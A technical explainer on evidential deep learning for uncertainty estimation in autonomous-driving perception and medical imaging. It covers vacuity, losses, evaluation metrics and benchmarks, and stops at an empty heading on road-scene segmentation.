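# Evidential uncertainty in autonomous driving and medical imaging

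## What an evidential network outputs and what it is meant to flag

Evidential deep learning trains neural networks to output, with each prediction, a measure of how much support it has. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, introduced the version for classification that most later work adapts. Researchers have since built it into driving perception software, which detects what surrounds a vehicle, and into medical imaging, where networks outline organs and tumours or suggest a diagnosis. A confident mistake can injure someone in either setting. Researchers hope the measure will flag predictions with little support, so that a vehicle's planner or a doctor can decline to rely on them.

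The method addresses a weakness of ordinary classifiers. A network that sorts images into K classes produces K raw outputs, z₁ to z_K, which the softmax function converts into probabilities pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σᵢ exp(zᵢ). These add up to one whatever the input, so a network trained only on cars, pedestrians and cyclists must divide all the probability among those three classes even when the camera shows a sofa lying on the motorway. An even split would indicate uncertainty, but nothing in training forces the network to produce one. Softmax also discards the overall level of the raw outputs, because only the differences between them affect the result. Values of (5, 1, 1) and (105, 101, 101) give identical probabilities, so softmax loses any information the level carried about how familiar the input was.

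Sensoy and colleagues show the effect by rotating a handwritten 1 in steps. Their softmax network labels it a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and a 5 between 110 and 130, assigning high probability to the wrong digit in both ranges.

### From raw outputs to vacuity

An evidential network keeps a standard classifier's layers up to the raw outputs but replaces the softmax. Suppose there are K = 3 classes, car, pedestrian and cyclist, with raw outputs of 27.0, 1.85 and 0.54. The first step is to make these outputs non-negative. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses the softplus function, log(1 + exp(z)), which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small positive ones. The results are the evidence e, here (27, 2, 1).

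The next step adds one to each value, αₖ = eₖ + 1, which gives α = (28, 3, 2). These are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities, whereas softmax gives only a single set. The distribution narrows as the parameters grow. Their sum is the Dirichlet strength S, here 33.

The belief in class k is eₖ/S, which gives 0.82 for car, 0.06 for pedestrian and 0.03 for cyclist. The vacuity, u = K/S = 3/33 = 0.09, is the share of belief assigned to no class, so the beliefs and vacuity always sum to one. The class probabilities are αₖ/S, or 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06, and each equals the class's belief plus a third of the vacuity. With no evidence at all, α = (1, 1, 1), S = 3, u = 1 and every class has probability one third. An ordinary softmax can also output three equal probabilities, but it has no separate value to show whether the classes have no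 support or equal support.

The vocabulary comes from subjective logic, a formalism in which an opinion can leave some belief unassigned to represent "I do not know". Gao and colleagues explain that evidence can be interpreted as a number of observations, but an evidence of 27 does not mean that the network has matched the image to 27 training examples. The network learns to output this value, and the formulas only convert it into belief and uncertainty. Whether the evidence drops when the network lacks knowledge depends on training.

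Adding one to each class's evidence is also a convention. Gao and colleagues point out that subjective logic does not require the total prior count to equal the number of classes, and that a later variant treats it as a setting to tune. Under this convention, thirty units of evidence give a vacuity of 0.09 with three classes and 0.40 with twenty, so a vacuity threshold chosen for one label set does not carry over to another with a different number of classes.

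Papers also differ on the first step, turning raw outputs into evidence. Sensoy and colleagues used ReLU, which sets every negative output to zero. *Learn to Accumulate Evidence from All Training Samples* (2023) compares ReLU with softplus and a plain exponential. It finds the exponential best and ReLU worst, because ReLU discards all the information in negative outputs. A network using ReLU therefore learns nothing from training images that end up with zero evidence, whatever their labels, as *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) also shows. Softplus reduces this problem, but a network using it has trouble unlearning strong evidence for a wrong class.

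When evidence is exp(zₖ), an evidential network is very close to the softmax classifier it replaces. Without the one added to each class's evidence, αₖ/S would be exactly the softmax formula. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) builds a simplified framework that includes the softmax classifier. The evidential version adds the fixed one, which pulls the probabilities towards being equal, strongly when evidence is scarce and negligibly when it is plentiful. It also adds a loss intended to make the amount of evidence meaningful.

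### The standard loss

Nobody labels training images with the right amount of evidence. The labels only name the correct class, so the network has to learn evidence indirectly through its loss, the number that training tries to make small. Sensoy and colleagues take the squared error between the label and the class probabilities and average it over the whole Dirichlet distribution. For one image this comes to

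Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(S + 1),

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The first sum penalises wrong probabilities. The second is the variance of the Dirichlet, which shrinks as S grows, so it rewards evidence in general. They tried two losses based on logarithms as well, and preferred the squared error because the other two produced excessive belief and less stable results.

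With this loss, a network can fit the labels well while producing plenty of evidence for wrong classes, as long as the right class has more. Sensoy and colleagues give the example of a digit classifier that treats a large circle as evidence for zero, even though some sixes contain the same circle. If those sixes are rare, weakening that evidence raises the loss on zeros more than it lowers the loss on sixes, so the misleading evidence stays.

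The method therefore adds a penalty on evidence for wrong classes, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It first resets α for the correct class to 1, so that only evidence for wrong classes is left. It then penalises the KL divergence between that Dirichlet and the one with every parameter equal to 1, which represents zero evidence. The weight of the penalty is λₜ = min(1, t/10), where t counts passes through the training data. The weight rises gradually so that the network has time to learn to classify images it gets wrong early on, and the penalty doesn't drive their evidence to zero permanently.

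In the worked example, if car is the right answer, the squared-error part of the loss is about 0.04 and the KL part about 0.55. If pedestrian is the right answer, they are about 1.56 and 3.62. So at full weight, even when the prediction is correct and fairly confident, the penalty for three stray units of evidence is more than ten times the squared error. The weight used in practice varies. *probly* (2026), a software library for uncertainty estimation, raises it to 1.0 over 100 passes for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but only to 0.01 for the thousand-class ImageNet. Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) report in *Invascal* that the KL term can reduce accuracy on road users that matter for safety.

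Every term in this loss refers to a training image labeled with one of the K classes. Training reduces the evidence the network assigns to familiar images it gets wrong, but low evidence for an unfamiliar input, such as the sofa, can only be a by-product. According to Gao and colleagues, the plain method lowers its confidence near the boundary between classes but can keep it high on kinds of input absent from training.

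### Ambiguity and ignorance

The literature usually sorts uncertainty by cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge, and more or better data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity in the data, so collecting more does not remove it. *The Road to Safety* (2024), a review of driving perception, lists sensor noise, occlusion, distance, rain and fog as aleatoric causes, and gaps in the training set's coverage of driving conditions as the epistemic cause. In medicine, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Uncertainty Estimation and its Application in Medical Imaging*, count measurement error and ambiguous annotation as aleatoric. Real cases mix the two. Fog causes aleatoric uncertainty by hiding objects, and it also causes epistemic uncertainty if the network's training data contained no fog.

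Vacuity depends only on the total amount of evidence. Turacan and colleagues show what it misses by comparing two Dirichlets over three classes. With α = (100, 1, 1), nearly all the support goes to one class. With α = (50, 50, 1), two classes have equally strong support, so the prediction is close to a coin toss. But S is 102 in the first case and 101 in the second, so the vacuity is 0.03 in both.

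Predictive entropy, −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, does separate them. It measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, and dividing by log K puts it on a scale from 0 to 1. The confident case scores 0.10 and the coin toss 0.68. But entropy can't distinguish strong, equal support for three classes from no evidence at all, because both give the maximum value. The table adds a third measure, dissonance, which Gao and colleagues define as the conflict between beliefs. For each class, it measures how closely the beliefs in the other classes match the belief in that class, and weights the result by the size of that class's belief.

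| α | Situation | Vacuity | Normalised entropy | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | no evidence | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| (28, 3, 2) | the worked example | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| (100, 1, 1) | one strong candidate | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| (50, 50, 1) | two strong candidates | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| (50, 50, 50) | three strong candidates | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A user needs separate columns to distinguish too little evidence from a large amount of conflicting evidence. Reporting only that "the uncertainty was high" doesn't specify which the network had.

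*Visualizing Uncertainty* (2026) draws vacuity and dissonance as separate heat maps over the image. In its medical example, a network grades a brain scan for Alzheimer's disease with a vacuity of 0.37 and a dissonance of 0.71, which means that some evidence is missing and the rest points to more than one stage of the disease. That dissonance would be impossible under Gao and colleagues' formula, where dissonance cannot exceed the total belief, which is 0.63 when the vacuity is 0.37. *Visualizing Uncertainty* presumably scales its measure differently, so values from different papers may not be comparable even when the measures have the same name.

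Vacuity and entropy are not firmly established as measures of epistemic and total uncertainty, although *probly* defines them that way. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) accepts vacuity as a summary of epistemic uncertainty, but notes that the Dirichlet does not cleanly separate epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty for each class, and that critics dispute whether the learned quantity behaves like epistemic uncertainty at all. Other methods also have trouble separating the two. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) tested a wide range of methods on ImageNet, including evidential ones, and found none that produced two estimates each tied to a single source of uncertainty.

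### The comparators and their running cost

Studies of evidential networks usually compare them with three alternatives. The simplest is the softmax baseline, which uses an ordinary network's highest class probability, or the entropy of its class probabilities, as the confidence score. This baseline needs almost no extra computation and is hard to outperform. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) compared confidence scores from four research fields on data that included tissue slides and wildlife photographs. A plain softmax score performed best overall.

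Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units during training to prevent overfitting. Monte Carlo (MC) dropout keeps doing this after training and runs the network on the same image many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) notes that engineers can apply the method to a network that is already trained, and that the result depends on the dropout rate and the architecture.

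A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting values. The networks should mostly agree on familiar inputs, and their disagreement is treated as epistemic uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) uses both methods to forecast vehicle paths. Each pass or each network predicts its own path, and the covariance of the paths around their mean gives the uncertainty. Ensembles often estimate epistemic uncertainty better than other methods, according to *The Road to Safety*, but they multiply training, memory and computing time by the number of networks.

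Turacan and colleagues measured how fast different networks label every point in a LiDAR scan, a 3D picture of the surroundings built from laser pulses. On an RTX 4090, a powerful desktop graphics card, the softmax network processed 70.8 scans a second, while MC dropout with 50 passes processed 3.6. Their evidential network, which adds two small output branches, processed 64.9.

Softmax takes 14 milliseconds per scan, the evidential head 15 and MC dropout 278. A car at 50 km/h covers almost four metres in 278 milliseconds. Fewer passes would narrow the gap but make the MC dropout estimate noisier. *ELLIPSE* (2026), which concerns path planning for robots, cites the same delay as a reason to prefer evidential methods on board.

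Speed is a much weaker reason to use an evidential network in a clinic than in a car. Someone waiting for a radiologist's report won't notice an extra quarter of a second, and a hospital with enough computing power to run five networks may be better off with an ensemble. The extra computation matters more for large 3D scans and on busy servers, but the case for an evidential network in medicine has to rest mainly on the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

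### What a flag does in a vehicle and in a clinic

In a vehicle, perception software takes data from cameras, LiDAR and radar and produces labels for pixels or points, boxes around objects, or a map seen from above. A planner uses these to choose a path and a speed. An evidential network can attach a vacuity and an entropy to each pixel, map cell or object. Flagging one of these means that the planner treats it differently. *The Road to Safety* describes a vehicle slowing down or stopping in a safe place when conditions degrade its sensors, and recognising types of object missing from the training set. It also describes how engineers can pick out recordings with high epistemic uncertainty offline and have people label them for the next round of training.

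The flag has to trigger an action that the vehicle can take by itself within a fraction of a second. It also has to be rare, because a car that brakes for every uncertain patch of vegetation endangers the traffic behind it.

A clinical flag instead directs the attention of a human reader, such as a radiologist or an ophthalmologist, to the model's output. Zou and colleagues distinguish two uses. In the first, the model handles a type of image it should know, such as a retinal photograph in screening for diabetic eye disease, and an uncertain result goes to an expert for diagnosis. In the second, the uncertainty screens out images that differ markedly from the training data before anyone relies on the prediction. The two uses call for different responses. An expert can settle a borderline case from the existing image, but a blurred photograph needs retaking, and a disease the model does not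 cover needs a different test. In segmentation, the flag may cover only part of an image, such as a stretch of a tumour's edge that the reader should redraw.

### Three claims in one

Papers that recommend evidential networks tend to claim that the uncertainty shows when a prediction is untrustworthy. This can mean that it marks errors on familiar data, that it marks unfamiliar inputs, or that it stays meaningful after the data have shifted. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for another, and the original experiments by Sensoy and colleagues show how easily the claims are confused.

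Sensoy and colleagues trained one network on handwritten digits and another on five classes of photographs, then discarded predictions above an uncertainty threshold. As they lowered the threshold, accuracy among the remaining predictions rose to 100 per cent. This supports the claim that high uncertainty flags errors on familiar data, although a plot of accuracy against the threshold does not show how many predictions remain.

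The unfamiliar inputs were letters for the digit network and five unseen classes for the photograph network. On these, the evidential network's outputs came closer to maximum uncertainty than those of softmax, MC dropout and ensembles. The comparison used entropy for fairness, because the other methods have no vacuity. The result therefore shows that the probabilities flattened out, but it does not establish that vacuity is the better detector, as many readers have since understood it to do.

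Training that improves one of these abilities can weaken the other. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained one classifier of everyday photographs in the standard way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images into one another. The CutMix classifier was better at detecting that images of digits were foreign, but worse at ranking its own mistakes on photographs. Li and colleagues conclude that a system should use two scores with separate thresholds, one to decide whether the input is familiar and the other to decide whether to trust the label. If both measures work, an evidential network can supply these scores in a single pass, using vacuity for the first and entropy for the second.

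A shift in the data is a different problem, because the classes stay the same while their appearance changes, as with a new scanner, another city or snow. Flagging every unfamiliar input can then be a mistake. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates apes from bears and is shown a breed of ape that was not in its training set. If it still answers "ape", the prediction is right even though the input is unfamiliar, and rejecting it gains nothing. A hospital that replaces its scanner wants the uncertainty to exceed the threshold on scans that the network now gets wrong and stay below it on the rest, even though the threshold was chosen using scans from the old machine. Apart from tests with deliberately corrupted images, the 2018 paper's closest example of such a shift is a rotated digit. The evidential network's uncertainty rises after about 50 degrees of rotation, roughly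 where the softmax network starts making errors, but the demonstration uses a single image of a 1.

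## How to test whether the uncertainty is right

A test on a single rotated digit is weak evidence for claims about vehicles or scanners. The strength of the evidence depends on how the test data differ from the training data and on the score used to summarise the result, and a poor choice of either can make weak uncertainty estimates look good. Manchingal, Amaritei and colleagues (2025) note in *Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* that work on driving lacks standard evaluation criteria, which makes methods hard to compare.

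### Kinds of shift, from the weakest evidence to the strongest

The easiest test is to add noise or blur to familiar images. Jaeger and colleagues applied 15 kinds of corruption at five intensities to small photographs. The correct label stays the same, so the tester can gradually raise the intensity and check whether the uncertainty rises along with the errors. But the tester chooses the corruption, and many networks were trained on similar noise to make them more robust. Simulated weather is a slightly better test for driving, because most cars eventually encounter fog and rain. But adding fog to a clear photograph with software doesn't reproduce the wet roads, changes in traffic or dirty lenses that can accompany real bad weather.

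Another test leaves a class, such as cyclists, out of training and checks whether the network flags it later. The camera and the streets stay the same, so a different sensor can't explain a good score. The result depends heavily on which class is left out, since a cyclist looks like a pedestrian and is therefore harder to flag than a sofa. To reduce this dependence, Jaeger and colleagues left out a random 40 per cent of the classes and drew a new selection for each of five training runs.

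Testing on a different dataset changes the camera, location and image processing at once. This gives stronger evidence than testing on a held-out class if both datasets show the same kind of scene. It gives weaker evidence if the datasets have nothing in common, because a network trained on house numbers can react differently to a photograph of a frog even if its uncertainty estimates are poor.

The most convincing test keeps the task and labels the same but uses data from a site, scanner, season or population that was not in the training data, because buyers will use the system on such data. Jaeger and colleagues trained two versions of a large image classifier on tissue slides, one with plain softmax and one with MC dropout. Both were right on 99.6 per cent of new slides from the training hospitals, but on slides from other hospitals the softmax version was right 83.4 per cent of the time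 and the dropout version 60.5 per cent.

Tests described as realistic don't always belong in this last group. Manchingal and colleagues photographed real race tracks, but the "uncertain" images in their test show cones that are fallen, scattered at random or laid out confusingly. Testing on these images is closer to testing on a held-out class than on a new circuit.

### What each score measures and leaves out

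When uncertainty is used to detect errors, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random uncertainty values score about 0.5. AUROC does not depend on how many predictions are wrong, and it doesn't provide a threshold. It is also an unfair way to compare two methods that make different mistakes. As Jaeger and colleagues point out, a method that damages the classifier can add errors that are easy to detect, which raises its AUROC. Evidential training changes the classifier, so this problem applies to every comparison between an evidential network and a softmax one.

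The same calculation can rank out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which are of a kind absent from training, against familiar ones. The resulting OOD AUROC does not depend on whether the network's answers were correct.

The false-positive rate at 95 per cent detection, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the OOD inputs. Some papers instead set the threshold to accept 95 per cent of familiar inputs and report the share of OOD inputs that are missed, so readers have to check the definition. FPR95 can reveal false alarms behind a high AUROC, but it does not show how far they outnumber correct detections. If a camera image has two million pixels and the only OOD object is a sofa covering 2,000 of them, an FPR95 of 5 per cent means 1,900 correctly flagged pixels and about 100,000 falsely flagged ones. Setting the detection threshold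 also requires the OOD inputs, which an engineer preparing a car for the road doesn't have.

Expected calibration error (ECE) tests whether confidence matches accuracy. In the example from *The Road to Safety*, when a network labels objects as cars with 80 per cent confidence, it should be right 80 per cent of the time. The tester groups predictions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Jaeger and colleagues stress that calibration and ranking are independent. Suppose a network is right 95 per cent of the time and assigns a confidence of 0.95 to every prediction. Its ECE is zero, but its error AUROC is 0.5, so the confidence does not help testers choose which predictions to reject. In segmentation, easy background pixels can dominate the average. For an evidential network, testers calculate ECE from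 the class probabilities, αₖ/S, so a low ECE does not show that vacuity works.

Some papers instead use an entropy-based calibration error, which groups predictions by normalised entropy and compares the average entropy in each group with its error rate. This treats an entropy of 0.3 as a 30 per cent chance of error, which is not generally true. The car in the earlier worked example had class probabilities of 0.85, 0.09 and 0.06, and a normalised entropy of 0.48. If a network outputs those values for 1,000 images and gets 850 right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its entropy-based error is 0.48 − 0.15 = 0.33. If it made the same predictions but gave the predicted class 0.97 and the other two 0.015 each, it would be badly overconfident, yet its entropy-based error would fall to about 0.01.

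The risk-coverage curve comes closest to the decision a user faces. Coverage is the share of predictions accepted at a given uncertainty threshold, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Relaxing the threshold traces the curve from the most certain predictions to full coverage, where the risk equals the network's overall error rate. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, and lower is better. AURC therefore reflects both the network's accuracy and how well its uncertainty ranks the predictions.

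Jaeger and colleagues recommend AURC for this reason, and in one of their comparisons it favours a different method from AUROC. ConfidNet adds a second network that estimates the probability the classifier gave to the correct class. On photographs in a hundred classes, it ranked errors better than MC dropout, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.875. But the dropout classifier was more accurate, at 75.5 per cent against 73.3, and had the better AURC, at 0.067 against 0.073, so a user would have met fewer undetected errors with it. However, AURC averages over thresholds that nobody would choose, such as accepting only the most certain tenth of scans, so the risk at a practical level of coverage is worth reporting as well.

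An outline is rarely just right or wrong, so testing segmentation also requires choosing how to score its errors. Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, suggest a continuous risk, such as one minus the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions from 0 to 1. They show how rank correlation can mislead using four scans with risks of 0.1, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.72, ranked perfectly by confidence. Swapping the first two scans in the ranking lowers the rank correlation exactly as much as swapping the last two, although only the first swap puts a bad outline ahead of the one good one. Selective risk, averaged over the four possible levels of coverage, rises from 0.335 for the perfect ranking to 0.435 after the first swap, but only to 0.336 after the second.

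### When unfamiliar inputs are not the wrong ones

OOD detection and error detection can give conflicting results, in either direction. In *Improving Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Medical Image Segmentation* (2022), Lambert, Forbes and colleagues trained networks to outline multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans. They tested softmax, MC dropout, ensembles and a feature-based method on 14 kinds of unusual input, from artificial interference to scans from other research datasets. They did not test an evidential network.

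One ensemble, which outlined both brain regions and lesions, separated an outside dataset from familiar scans perfectly, with an OOD AUROC of 1.00. But its outlines were about as accurate on the outside scans as on the familiar ones, with average Dice scores of 0.67 and 0.68. A hospital that rejected scans by the ensemble's uncertainty score would have discarded the whole outside dataset with almost no gain in average accuracy.

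A softmax network trained only on lesions had the opposite problem. When Lambert and colleagues added an interference pattern called spikes to the scans, the network's Dice score fell from 0.67 to 0.19, but its OOD AUROC was only 0.15. This means the corrupted scans had lower uncertainty than the clean ones in about 85 per cent of comparisons. This may be partly because the uncertainty score was averaged over the whole scan, and a network that finds hardly any lesions can have low uncertainty almost everywhere.

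A score that excels at detecting unrelated images can be among the worst at finding a classifier's mistakes. Mahalanobis distance measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training images. Jaeger and colleagues used it with a classifier of house numbers, and it detected unrelated photographs with an AUROC of 0.99, slightly ahead of softmax at 0.98. They then tested how well both scores found the mistakes that a classifier of everyday photographs made on new subtypes of its known classes. Mahalanobis distance scored 0.63 and softmax 0.78.

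The usual OOD test penalises an uncertainty score for flagging a familiar image that the network gets wrong, because the image counts as familiar. Jaeger and colleagues remove such images when they test on new classes.

### Why accuracy belongs beside every uncertainty score

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions and 50 of them are wrong. A threshold rejects 80 per cent of the wrong predictions and 10 per cent of the right ones. That leaves 10 wrong and 855 right, so the error rate among accepted predictions is 10/865, or 1.2 per cent.

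Then the hospital replaces its scanner, and half of the predictions are wrong. If the threshold still rejects 80 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the right ones, it leaves 100 wrong and 450 right. The error rate among accepted predictions is now 100/550, or 18 per cent.

The uncertainty still ranks predictions as well as it did before, and the AUROC doesn't change if the rejection rates stay the same at every threshold. But almost one accepted prediction in five is now wrong, so the system is no longer safe. To bring that error rate back to about 1.2 per cent without rejecting more of the right predictions, the system would have to reject 495 of the 500 wrong ones instead of 400.

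In practice the ranking can deteriorate at the same time. Jaeger and colleagues tested a smaller softmax classifier on the tissue slides, and all four scores were worse at the unfamiliar hospitals. Accuracy fell from 94.0 to 73.9 per cent and error AUROC from 0.89 to 0.71, while ECE rose from 0.01 to 0.14 and AURC from 0.010 to 0.143.

They don't have to. AUROC can rise and ECE can fall while a network becomes useless, as in this invented example of a classifier with at least ten classes:

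| | Confidence | Predictions | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.90 | 900 | 870 |
| Before the shift | 0.70 | 100 | 80 |
| After the shift | 0.80 | 100 | 80 |
| After the shift | 0.10 | 900 | 70 |

After the shift, accuracy drops from 95 to 15 per cent, but ECE and AUROC both improve, so a paper that reported only those two scores would make the model appear to have improved. ECE falls from 0.07 to 0.02 because confidence was somewhat too low before the shift and is close to the true accuracy afterwards. AUROC, counting ties as half, rises from 0.66 to 0.75 because most of the errors are now in the low-confidence group.

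Some uncertainty scores can improve while a model becomes less accurate. This happened to a mild degree with the softmax classifier that Jaeger and colleagues tested on wildlife photographs. On the shifted test set, accuracy fell from 76.2 to 73.2 per cent, while AUROC rose from 0.891 to 0.903 and ECE improved from 0.14 to 0.11. AURC worsened from 0.062 to 0.070. Evaluations therefore need to report both the uncertainty scores and accuracy, or its equivalent for segmentation and object detection, on the same shifted data.

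### What the general benchmarks found

FD-Shifts, a benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, uses six image classification datasets to compare confidence scores by AURC on familiar images, corrupted images, new subtypes or sites, and new classes. It keeps the classifier and its training fixed as far as each method allows. Plain softmax did best overall, and methods from OOD research led mainly when the new images came from an entirely different context. The results also cast doubt on the separation of uncertainty types. With MC dropout, disagreement between passes is the usual epistemic measure and should be most useful under a shift, but it showed no clear advantage there over the usual aleatoric measure. FD-Shifts did not include an evidential method.

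In *ValUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) examined that separation directly for segmentation. They used lung scans in which four people had independently outlined the nodules, so differences between the outlines show real ambiguity. To create a lack of knowledge, they trained on benign nodules and tested on malignant ones, or trained on one nodule texture and tested on another. For street scenes, they trained on images from a computer game, tested on real photographs, and swapped some labels at random to add ambiguity.

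If the theory holds, aleatoric uncertainty should match the disagreement between annotators, and epistemic uncertainty should pick out the shifted images without matching that disagreement. These predictions mostly held on artificial scans of spheres and cubes. On the real lung scans, epistemic measures picked out the shifted images, but they often matched the annotators' disagreement too.

Kahl and colleagues also compared methods on five uses of uncertainty, including OOD detection, error detection and calibration. Ensembles were the most robust overall. Running one network on several altered copies of an image was often an alternative that needed less computation. Results also depended heavily on how the pixel uncertainties were combined into one score per image. They tested five kinds of network, none of them evidential, but their design would suit an evidential network well. After training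 on benign nodules, its vacuity should rise on malignant ones and stay low along blurred edges where the annotators disagree.

Zenk and colleagues study whether to accept or reject the whole outline of a 3D medical scan. They use five public collections and include realistic shifts. They object to adding artificially damaged outlines to the tests, because the segmentation network didn't produce those outlines and its uncertainty can't be tested on them. The score that worked best in their benchmark was the average Dice between pairs of ensemble members. Each network outlines the same scan, and low overlap between the outlines marks a likely failure. A single evidential network produces only one outline per pass, so it cannot supply this score directly. The paper's summary of its findings mentions no evidential method.

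The comparison by Mucsányi and colleagues included evidential networks, but it covers everyday photographs, as does the more recent work by Li and colleagues (2026). Anyone buying an evidential system for a car or a clinic will probably have to ask for the relevant test.

### A checklist

- Test on at least one site, scanner, season or population that played no part in training or tuning. State exactly what changed.

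- Keep all the data from one patient, or one drive, on the same side of the split between training and test data. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026), in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, describe a comparison of 15 networks for Alzheimer's disease that used 3,134 scans from 639 people and split them by scan. Scans of the same person could end up on both sides, so the results don't show how the networks would perform on new patients.

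- Compare with strong baselines: softmax confidence and entropy from an equally well-tuned network of the same design, and a deep ensemble. The numerical precision matters too. Very high softmax probabilities can round to exactly 1, which makes them impossible to rank. With one large classifier, Jaeger and colleagues measured a softmax AUROC of 0.69 at 16-bit precision, 0.86 at the standard 32-bit precision and 0.95 at 64-bit. An evidential network that beats the 32-bit result may only be beating a rounding error.

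- Report vacuity and entropy separately, and use entropy for the softmax network as well. Otherwise a gain from flatter class probabilities can pass for a gain from vacuity.

- Train each method several times from different random starting values, or seeds, and report the spread. On noisy scans, the OOD AUROC of Lambert and colleagues' lesion-only softmax network averaged 0.40 over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 0.36. One lucky run could have supported almost any conclusion.

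- Print accuracy, coverage and selective risk together, for both the familiar and the shifted data.

- Fix the rejection threshold before the test, using separate familiar data, and leave it alone. Jaeger and colleagues set thresholds to keep the accepted error rate at or below 15 per cent. The limit held on familiar images but started to fail once the images were corrupted. Choosing a new threshold with the help of the shifted test labels would have hidden that failure, and a hospital with a new scanner does not have those labels on the first day.

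## Segmenting road scenes from cameras and LiDAR

Segmentation networks assign a class, such as road, building or pedestrian, to every pixel of a camera image or every point of a LiDAR scan. Panoptic segmentation also distinguishes individual objects, so two pedestrians side by side get separate outlines. Both tasks amount to classifying every pixel, so the evidential method applies directly and gives each pixel its own evidence, vacuity and entropy.

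The classes in road scenes are far less balanced than in the digit experiments. Road, buildings and vegetation fill most of an image, while a distant pedestrian may cover a few dozen pixels out of two million. The network may detect or miss that pedestrian depending on the training settings.

### Converting a segmentation network

The usual way to make a segmentation network evidential is to remove the softmax, pass the raw outputs through softplus and add one. Sirohi, Marvi and colleagues (2022) did this to EfficientPS, a panoptic network for camera images, in *Uncertainty-aware Panoptic Segmentation*. They tested it on Cityscapes, a set of 5,000 labelled street photographs, and measured accuracy by panoptic quality (PQ), which combines how many objects and regions a network finds with how well it outlines them. Using ReLU instead of softplus lowered PQ from 63.4 to 62.6 per cent.

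The choice of loss made a bigger difference. Besides the squared error, Sensoy and colleagues had proposed two losses based on logarithms. If α* is the Dirichlet parameter of the correct class, the marginal likelihood loss is

log S − log α*,

which is the ordinary cross-entropy of the class probability α*/S. The expected cross-entropy averages the cross-entropy over the whole Dirichlet distribution instead, which gives

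ψ(S) − ψ(α*),

where ψ is the digamma function, close to the logarithm for large numbers and lower for small ones. For the earlier example of α = (28, 3, 2), with car as the correct class, the two losses are 0.16 and 0.17, against 0.04 for the squared error. If the correct class is pedestrian, they are 2.40 and 2.56, against 1.56.

The gap widens when the network is badly wrong, because the squared error cannot exceed 2, while the other two losses have no upper limit. Suppose a pixel shows a pedestrian, but the network outputs α = (100, 1, 1), with all the evidence for car. A small increase in pedestrian evidence then lowers the marginal likelihood loss about 26 times as fast as it lowers the squared error. If a network trained with squared error learns to miss pedestrians, it therefore gets only a weak gradient to correct the mistake.

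The results on Cityscapes fit this. Sirohi and colleagues measured a PQ of 63.4 per cent with the marginal likelihood, 61.3 with the expected cross-entropy and 55.5 with the squared error. For countable objects such as cars and people, the figures were 55.8, 52.4 and 41.5. They conclude that the squared error, the recommended loss in the original method, does not suit data with many unbalanced classes.

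They also had to reduce the weight of the KL term, which penalizes evidence for wrong classes. Raising the weight to 1, as in the original method, made the network underconfident, so they raised it to only 0.06, over 60 passes through the data. For LiDAR, Sirohi, Marvi and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware LiDAR Panoptic Segmentation*, used a weight of 0.065, reached after 20 passes. In the car example, the penalty would be 0.55 at full weight, more than three times the marginal likelihood loss, but is about 0.03 at a weight of 0.06, a fifth of that loss.

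### Keeping rare classes

Every loss above adds up errors pixel by pixel, so a class with few pixels has little influence on training. A common remedy is the Lovász loss, which approximates IoU, the overlap between the predicted and true regions of a class. It penalizes missing all the pedestrians about as much as missing all the road. In the camera study, Sirohi and colleagues computed this loss from the evidential class probabilities and added it to the marginal likelihood. PQ rose from 63.4 to 64.1 per cent overall, and from 55.8 to 56.8 per cent for countable objects.

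Another remedy is to weight the classes. Hammam, Bonarens and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Out-of-Domain Objects with Dirichlet Deep Neural Networks*, multiply the loss for each class by one minus its share of the pixels. If road covers 40 per cent of the pixels, its weight is 0.6, while a class with 1 per cent gets 0.99 and one with 0.1 per cent gets 0.999. This reduces the influence of the dominant classes but hardly helps the rarest ones.

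LiDAR segmentation also has to deal with empty space. The LiDAR network of Sirohi and colleagues divides the surroundings into 480 × 360 × 32 cells, about 5.5 million, and most contain no laser return. When they trained on all the cells, accuracy stopped improving after a while. When they trained only on occupied cells, the uncertainty was poorly calibrated. Training on all the cells first and then on the occupied ones for some final passes improved both accuracy and calibration.

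### The same networks with five kinds of training

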